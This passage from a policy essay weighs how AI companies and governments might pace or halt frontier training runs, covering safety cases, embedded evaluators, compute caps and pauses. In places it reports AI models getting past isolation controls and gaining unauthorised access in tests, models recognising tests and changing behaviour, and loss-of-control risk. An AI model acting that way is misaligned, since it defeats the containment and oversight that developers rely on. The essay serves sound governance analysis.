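Under the guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to verify its claims. But the guidelines do not list the committee or the auditors among those who can veto a run, so to stop one they would have to persuade someone who can.

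The guidelines also cover stopping a run that has already begun. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on a safety case if staff discover something that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. Training should also stop automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. With this rule, OpenAI would not need to persuade a busy executive to interrupt an expensive run. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings and the changes it has made.

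OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them over the following weeks. The guidelines also leave out pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI had said in August that it considered reinforcement learning runs among the riskiest work because they can combine a highly capable model with access to tools and networks, so it is reasonable to concentrate on them. But by the time anyone writes the safety case, the company has already committed a lot of computing power to pretraining a new model.

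### Training or only release?

OpenAI's rules cover more of the training process than its main rivals' rules appear to. The Preparedness Framework applies during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and the September guidelines would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and release.

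According to Axios, Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it rolled back its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

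Both companies could have been right, since one may have had better safeguards than the other. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and Axios notes that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This states an intention but doesn't identify any result that would lead the company to stop a particular run.

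Google DeepMind's position is less clear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared Google DeepMind's framework with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies had set conditions for halting development, as well as release, if their safeguards could not manage the risks, but said they might update their policies. Anthropic has since weakened its promise about training, so the early wording is poor evidence of what Google DeepMind would do now.

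### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by about six weeks, until at least January, to address safety and security concerns. He stressed that the decision was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

In this respect the delay was more cautious than OpenAI's pauses, which came after something had gone wrong. But its end point was less definite. Lotz reports the earliest date pretraining could begin and gives no test that Anthropic must pass first. If the concerns remained in January, outsiders would have no agreed measure for arguing that the company should wait longer.

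Amodei does not regard the delay as a step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and he wants to go slowly enough to make those choices well.

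The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low partly because Anthropic would delay only the pretraining run and continue its other research.

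Nobody can check this estimate against past cases, and a different model might give a different number. But a six-week delay still sets progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers who can't start a run can spend the time improving the methods they will use in it.

Those six weeks might also be useful even if they hardly delay dangerous capabilities, because a company can correct a known security weakness in that time. It probably can't learn how to make an AI behave safely once the AI is far more capable than people, which Lifland and his colleagues think will take many years. They would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They therefore disagree with Amodei mainly about how much remains to be learned and whether one country can slow down for long enough without the other.

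Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. He hopes this will be a first step towards preventing AI systems from building ever better successors without human guidance. Lifland's group expects this to have a greater effect than the January delay. Using its model, the group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

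The waiting period comes after training, so it would not stop a run from starting. It could still affect later runs, because developers would have to wait before using their best model to prepare its successor.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also published an essay. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. In August, Altman had said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on such standards.

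### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside experts could contribute little to a decision about training, because companies often gave them a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late, because some of the most serious risks can arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. These risks may also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the finished model.

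Apollo proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. It had an interest in this proposal because it hoped to do the work, but the events of 2026 supported its argument about timing. The July incident involved at least one model that OpenAI had not yet released, and the September incident involved one that OpenAI was still training.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the autumn, and Amodei reports that it has begun working with them. Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also provide "employee level" access. Ten days later, OpenAI published the terms it wanted outside assessors to accept. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these included time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors made them public. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could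 use, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response to an embarrassing finding.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

Apollo Research's part of the pilot is the most relevant to training. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas, but Apollo may publicly explain those limits. This permission matters because a favourable report means little if readers don't know what the evaluators could see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes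 a shorter project, in which its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Critics thought OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He thought the pilot might satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI had made weaker commitments.

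Even with full access, the evaluators would not have a veto, unlike the executives who review a safety case. They can investigate and publish, and a critical report could embarrass the company into stopping.

### Dissent among the staff

A dissenting report is useful only if employees feel safe writing one. OpenAI announced on 9 October, less than two weeks after publishing its guidelines, that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead the company's safety cases programme.

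According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

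Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they explained that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the July incident. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. They also feared that the dismissals, and the company's statements about them, had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or consult outside experts.

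Outsiders can't settle who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially secrets about security. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified, because employees who don't know exactly what was forbidden may say less than they are allowed to. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating clearly what its staff may tell an evaluator. The terms of its November pilot include a section on discussions with employees.

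Others had left by choice. In early October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. Several senior safety leaders had already left by August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman thought even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

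On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those available to the public, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarises the report, adds that staff accused managers of putting the race to develop AI ahead of safety.

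OpenAI said that its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. If Anthropic is right about internal models, deciding not to release one comes too late to prevent some of the danger, and the decision to train it matters more.

Amodei announced the pretraining delay six days after the Axios report. He said no incident had prompted the delay, but his employees' concerns may have.

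### What the law requires

The main laws that apply to AI companies do not require government permission to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed, a website that covers AI, describes it as a safety and transparency law, and the disclosures it requires are tied mainly to a model's release. The European Union regulates the most capable general-purpose models under its AI Act, which has an accompanying code of practice.

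OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with these laws. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they might get around human oversight. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company's promise about safeguards during development is in the Preparedness Framework, so it could probably weaken that promise without breaking either law, much as Anthropic changed its own policy in February.

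Both companies now say they want stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and said the company would support state laws in the meantime. Amodei's November essay is more specific about training. He proposed that companies be required to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and that government agencies or licensed organisations test the models.

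He also proposed letting the government block any training run, commercial release or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a well-defined procedure, so that they could not make arbitrary decisions in secret. This would give someone outside the company a veto, which neither OpenAI's guidelines nor its embedded evaluators provide.

Lifland supports the idea but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature. An official would have to decide what counts as unacceptable using much the same incomplete evidence as the company. He still thinks this would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. His group would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Officials could apply such a limit without judging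 whether each safety argument was sound, but it would also slow research that posed no danger.

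## Do the earlier cases offer a guide for AI training runs?

An official who could block a training run would have little theory for testing the company's safety argument. Physicists and biologists have faced this problem before, so people who worry about AI have looked to those cases for a method. Katja Grace studied Asilomar for this reason, and David Robinson recommended the nuclear industry as a model after leaving OpenAI. Max Tegmark, one of the two researchers who found the flaw in the collider safety argument, drew on the Trinity test.

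### The Compton constant

In May 2025, Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses people in every respect. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call this probability the Compton constant. He told The Guardian that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for worldwide safety rules.

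Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. The figure appears to rest on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which used games to estimate how often weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones. At one fixed gap in ability, the success rates ranged from 9.4 to 51.7 per cent.

These games were much simpler than real supervision, and the stronger models misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. Engels and colleagues called their work a first small step and wanted to repeat it in realistic settings. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a long extrapolation. Engels and colleagues also called the story of Compton's odds apocryphal.

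Experts' estimates differ widely. Engels and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the likely outcome, while Yann LeCun, also a pioneer of the field, considers the chance negligible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 per cent. All of these are estimates in Knight's sense, and a Compton constant published by a company would be one too.

AI companies might still learn something from trying to calculate their chance of losing control of their AI. The Reactor Safety Study ranked dangers usefully even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. A company attempting the calculation would likewise have to list the ways it might lose control and show which assumptions mattered most.

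Engels and colleagues also compare AI with industries that already have numerical targets. American standards call for fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of reactor core damage. Regulators can compare the aircraft target with a long record of flights, but nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI.

### A decision that recurs

The Trinity test showed in one morning that a bomb of that kind would not ignite the air. AI developers face their decision again with each new model, so a risk that seems tolerable once can add up. Engels and colleagues express this with a formula. If each attempt to control a more powerful system has a probability p of permanent failure, and the attempts come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is

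P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The time until this chance falls to one half is

t½ = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

If developers trained four such systems a year and each carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 17 years. At 10 per cent per system, it would take about 20 months.

The formula assumes that p stays the same. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train, inspect and restrain their models. He is right that p can fall as developers learn, but it can also rise. In the games, supervision generally became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

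Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts that good choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about whether the same kind of careful work will be enough for much more capable systems. Experience with current models cannot settle that, although each training run lets forecasters check their predictions.

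### Bounds and natural analogues

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could bound the danger because they knew how hot air loses energy. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. The closest candidates are the scaling laws, which relate a model's size and computing power to its performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. But these laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and could break down beyond the range developers have tried.

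Even a scaling law that never failed would predict a model's score, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, which suggests that a better score need not make a model proportionately more valuable. Danger need not rise in proportion to the score either. The number of available chips limits how much computation a training run can use, but nobody knows how to calculate the most harm a model could do from the amount of computation used to train it.

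A developer can sometimes argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it tries to do. This comes closest to a bounding argument, and it works well for a model that fails at every step of a dangerous task. However, it stops working as models improve, which is when people most need it. It also depends on tests that reveal what the model can do. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases tell developers to watch for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour.

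A natural analogue is also hard to find. Cosmic rays had been colliding for billions of years before anyone built a collider, but AI training does not occur in nature. The human mind is one possible comparison, and Amodei likens AI to it as a source of both great good and great harm. Humanity has survived many clever and malicious people, but nobody could copy them thousands of times or run them faster. Humans' treatment of less intelligent species is not reassuring either.

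Earlier AI models are a closer comparison, and none has caused a global catastrophe. But they were less capable than the model a company is about to train, just as most cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon were weaker than those at RHIC.

### Staging a run

Like the Chicago pile, a training run is easier to divide into stages than the Trinity explosion was. Developers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, test each one, and continue only if they are satisfied with the results.

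On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry proceed in stages, with developers showing at each of a series of capability thresholds that they had adequate safeguards before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Developers would judge when a model had reached a threshold using several tests, including its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. OpenAI argued for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

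The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. Fermi knew his threshold, and his foil readings showed how close the pile was to it. Perplexity can show that a model is changing, but nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous.

Fermi's measurements were also harmless, since indium foil could not start a chain reaction. Testing an AI model means running it, sometimes with access to tools, so the test may expose people to the danger it is supposed to detect. NASA had a similar problem with the Apollo quarantine, because the capsule reached the ocean before anyone had examined the crew for lunar microbes.

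Finally, Fermi had time to react because delayed neutrons slowed the reaction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing at a drastic pace since roughly the summer and that developers should slow down so that their safety work could catch up. Amodei's later essay proposes a limit on the fastest part of the process, in which AI models help build their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

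The waiting period would act somewhat like the delayed neutrons, by keeping each generation from following the last too quickly. But physicists had measured the delayed neutrons, whereas the figure of 60 to 90 days is a judgment about how much time people need. Lifland and his colleagues, who would prefer a longer wait, estimate that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

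### When the hazard can act on its container

Unlike the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, which sometimes survived longer than their designers expected, a capable AI model may look for a way out of containment while pursuing some other goal. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that during internal security tests in which it had reduced its models' safeguards, the models got past controls meant to isolate them.

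This changes how much we can trust a calculation of the barrier's strength. A fault tree works best when parts fail by accident and largely independently. A system that can look for weaknesses will try the weakest barrier first, and a method that defeats one barrier may help it defeat the next. Gryphon's analysts faced the same difficulty with human attackers and settled for a break-even figure.

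OpenAI's guidelines set out several layers of protection. According to 卜, developers should secure the isolated environment where a model runs and the research systems around it, have testers attack them continually, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should also catch known kinds of misbehaviour. These measures are sensible, and the records could help investigators even after a failure. But each new model may be able to do things the last one could not, so barriers that held before may not hold for it.

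Containment must also keep people out. Someone who steals a model can run it without any of the safeguards its developer used. Biologists rejected weakened forms of mirror life partly for a similar reason.

### Safety cases

Without a bound, a natural analogue or a container they can fully trust, AI companies have turned to safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require a safety case to cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, how they isolate it and how they monitor it. Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find but doesn't fill them. If nobody understands why a model behaves well in tests, the safety case can only record that it did. OpenAI describes safety cases as something it is working towards.

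Safety cases can fail even when engineers understand the machine. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case missed the danger. They assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm that.

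The physics of fuel and hot pipes was well understood, so a lack of theory did not cause that failure. AI companies face both missing theory and the temptation to assume the conclusion. A team that has already bought the computing power and pretrained the model will want to conclude that it can go ahead, and it can point to the previous model's good behaviour, which is evidence similar to the Nimrod's flying record. OpenAI's dissenting report should help, provided the dissenter can delay a run in practice.

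In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) rejects safety cases as the main way to control the speed of AI development. Under the system he criticises, a company can deploy a model only after arguing convincingly that it will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns.

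Westover first supposes that the auditors have a magic box that always shows correctly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks the system would still be a mistake. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, from a company that never deployed it. The company would also keep developing models at full speed until the box showed that it should stop, which might leave too little time for an international agreement. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only at the edge. A company that slows down now, accepting some disadvantage, gives other companies and countries better evidence that it is serious than one that promises to stop later.

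Real auditors have no such box, and Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If he is right, strict auditors would have to reject every such model. But he expects commercial pressure to let companies carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". He also warns that the system might halt development for too long. These objections are compatible, because auditors without a reliable theory could be too strict or too lenient. They could also treat one company more leniently than another.

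OpenAI's version partly avoids the problem of stopping too late, because the company must write the safety case before it continues a reinforcement learning run. But it is weaker in that OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes. Westover's point about theft applies to both versions unless the safety case covers the company's security as well as the model's behaviour.

Requiring a safety case still gives a company a strong reason to pay for the missing research, because the company cannot train its next model until it has defended its assumptions. Westover may underrate this benefit. But the requirement works only if somebody is willing to reject a weak case, which becomes harder the more a delay costs.

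### Limits on computing power

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities: making AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. In his terms, a system of safety cases makes holding back depend on judging the danger, which people currently do badly. The AI Futures Project wants a form of restraint that depends less on that judgment.

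Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on such research, 19 per cent on serving customers, and 4 per cent on other research, such as safety. After the change, capabilities research gets 19 per cent, serving customers 51 per cent, and other research 11 per cent.

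Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of progress as AI improves itself, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

Like the early rule on exclusion distances for reactors, the cap relies on something officials can measure without knowing how an accident would begin. But distance gave some direct protection, while a cap mainly provides time, so its value depends on how people use that time.

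Somebody must also choose the percentage, and auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, even though a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. These judgments are easier than deciding whether a new kind of mind is safe, but companies would have good reason to dispute them.

Amodei, quoted by Lifland, prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would let a company move quickly if its safety work went well, which a fixed cap would not allow. But someone has to judge whether the improvements are sufficient, and Westover distrusts that judgment. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, also favours using risk assessments to decide when companies may use a model internally.

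The two approaches are compatible. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) compares a cap with a rule that limits companies to older models for AI research, and finds the cap about as good or slightly better. Politics aside, the best policy would combine the immediate effect of a cap with the longer-term effect of a delay. Westover wants governments to consider the risks of particular models when they set the pace, and his colleagues support letting the government block a training run. They mainly object to relying on safety cases before the science of risk assessment is mature.

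### Stopping or slowing down

Other people think no safety argument available now could justify the largest runs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on them at a conference in New York in November 2026. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Companies could use the pause to make those models more secure and to help repair weaknesses in essential infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrower technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years.

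Lifland and his colleagues, who also want a pause, would resume research slowly if China refused an agreement and seemed determined to race ahead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 kilometres an hour, but changed this to 85 after reading that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model in its research.

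Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a halt. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that stopping would be a blunder if developers later had to restart from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed to what institutions can handle, but admits that nobody has yet worked out what this would mean in practice.

A pause can be conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a company stops frontier training, moves staff to safety work and products, and starts again if its rivals do not follow. This would limit what the company could lose. The biologists' 1974 moratorium had a similar attraction, because a meeting a few months later was due to reconsider it. But Irving points out that a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

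In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace argues that excessive regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little, and that people are unlikely to abandon a valuable technology for very long. The earlier cases give her second claim mixed support. Recombinant DNA research resumed within a year and its rules loosened as the evidence improved, but SCoPEx never flew, and some suspended pathogen projects have waited more than a year for a decision. AI has far more money behind it than SCoPEx or the pathogen projects, which makes an accidental permanent halt less likely.

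At the New York conference, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on all advanced training, because the necessary chips and knowledge may spread. It is weaker against a pause on only the biggest runs, which need large data centres that are hard to hide and that few companies can afford.

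Audits of computing power could replace some of the surveillance Hodak fears, since inspectors would watch companies and data centres instead of the general public. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could evade nearly any limit on AI research by using unmonitored chips. That includes rules that aren't about computing power, such as Amodei's waiting period, so even people who want only to slow down would need inspectors to know where the chips are and what they are used for.
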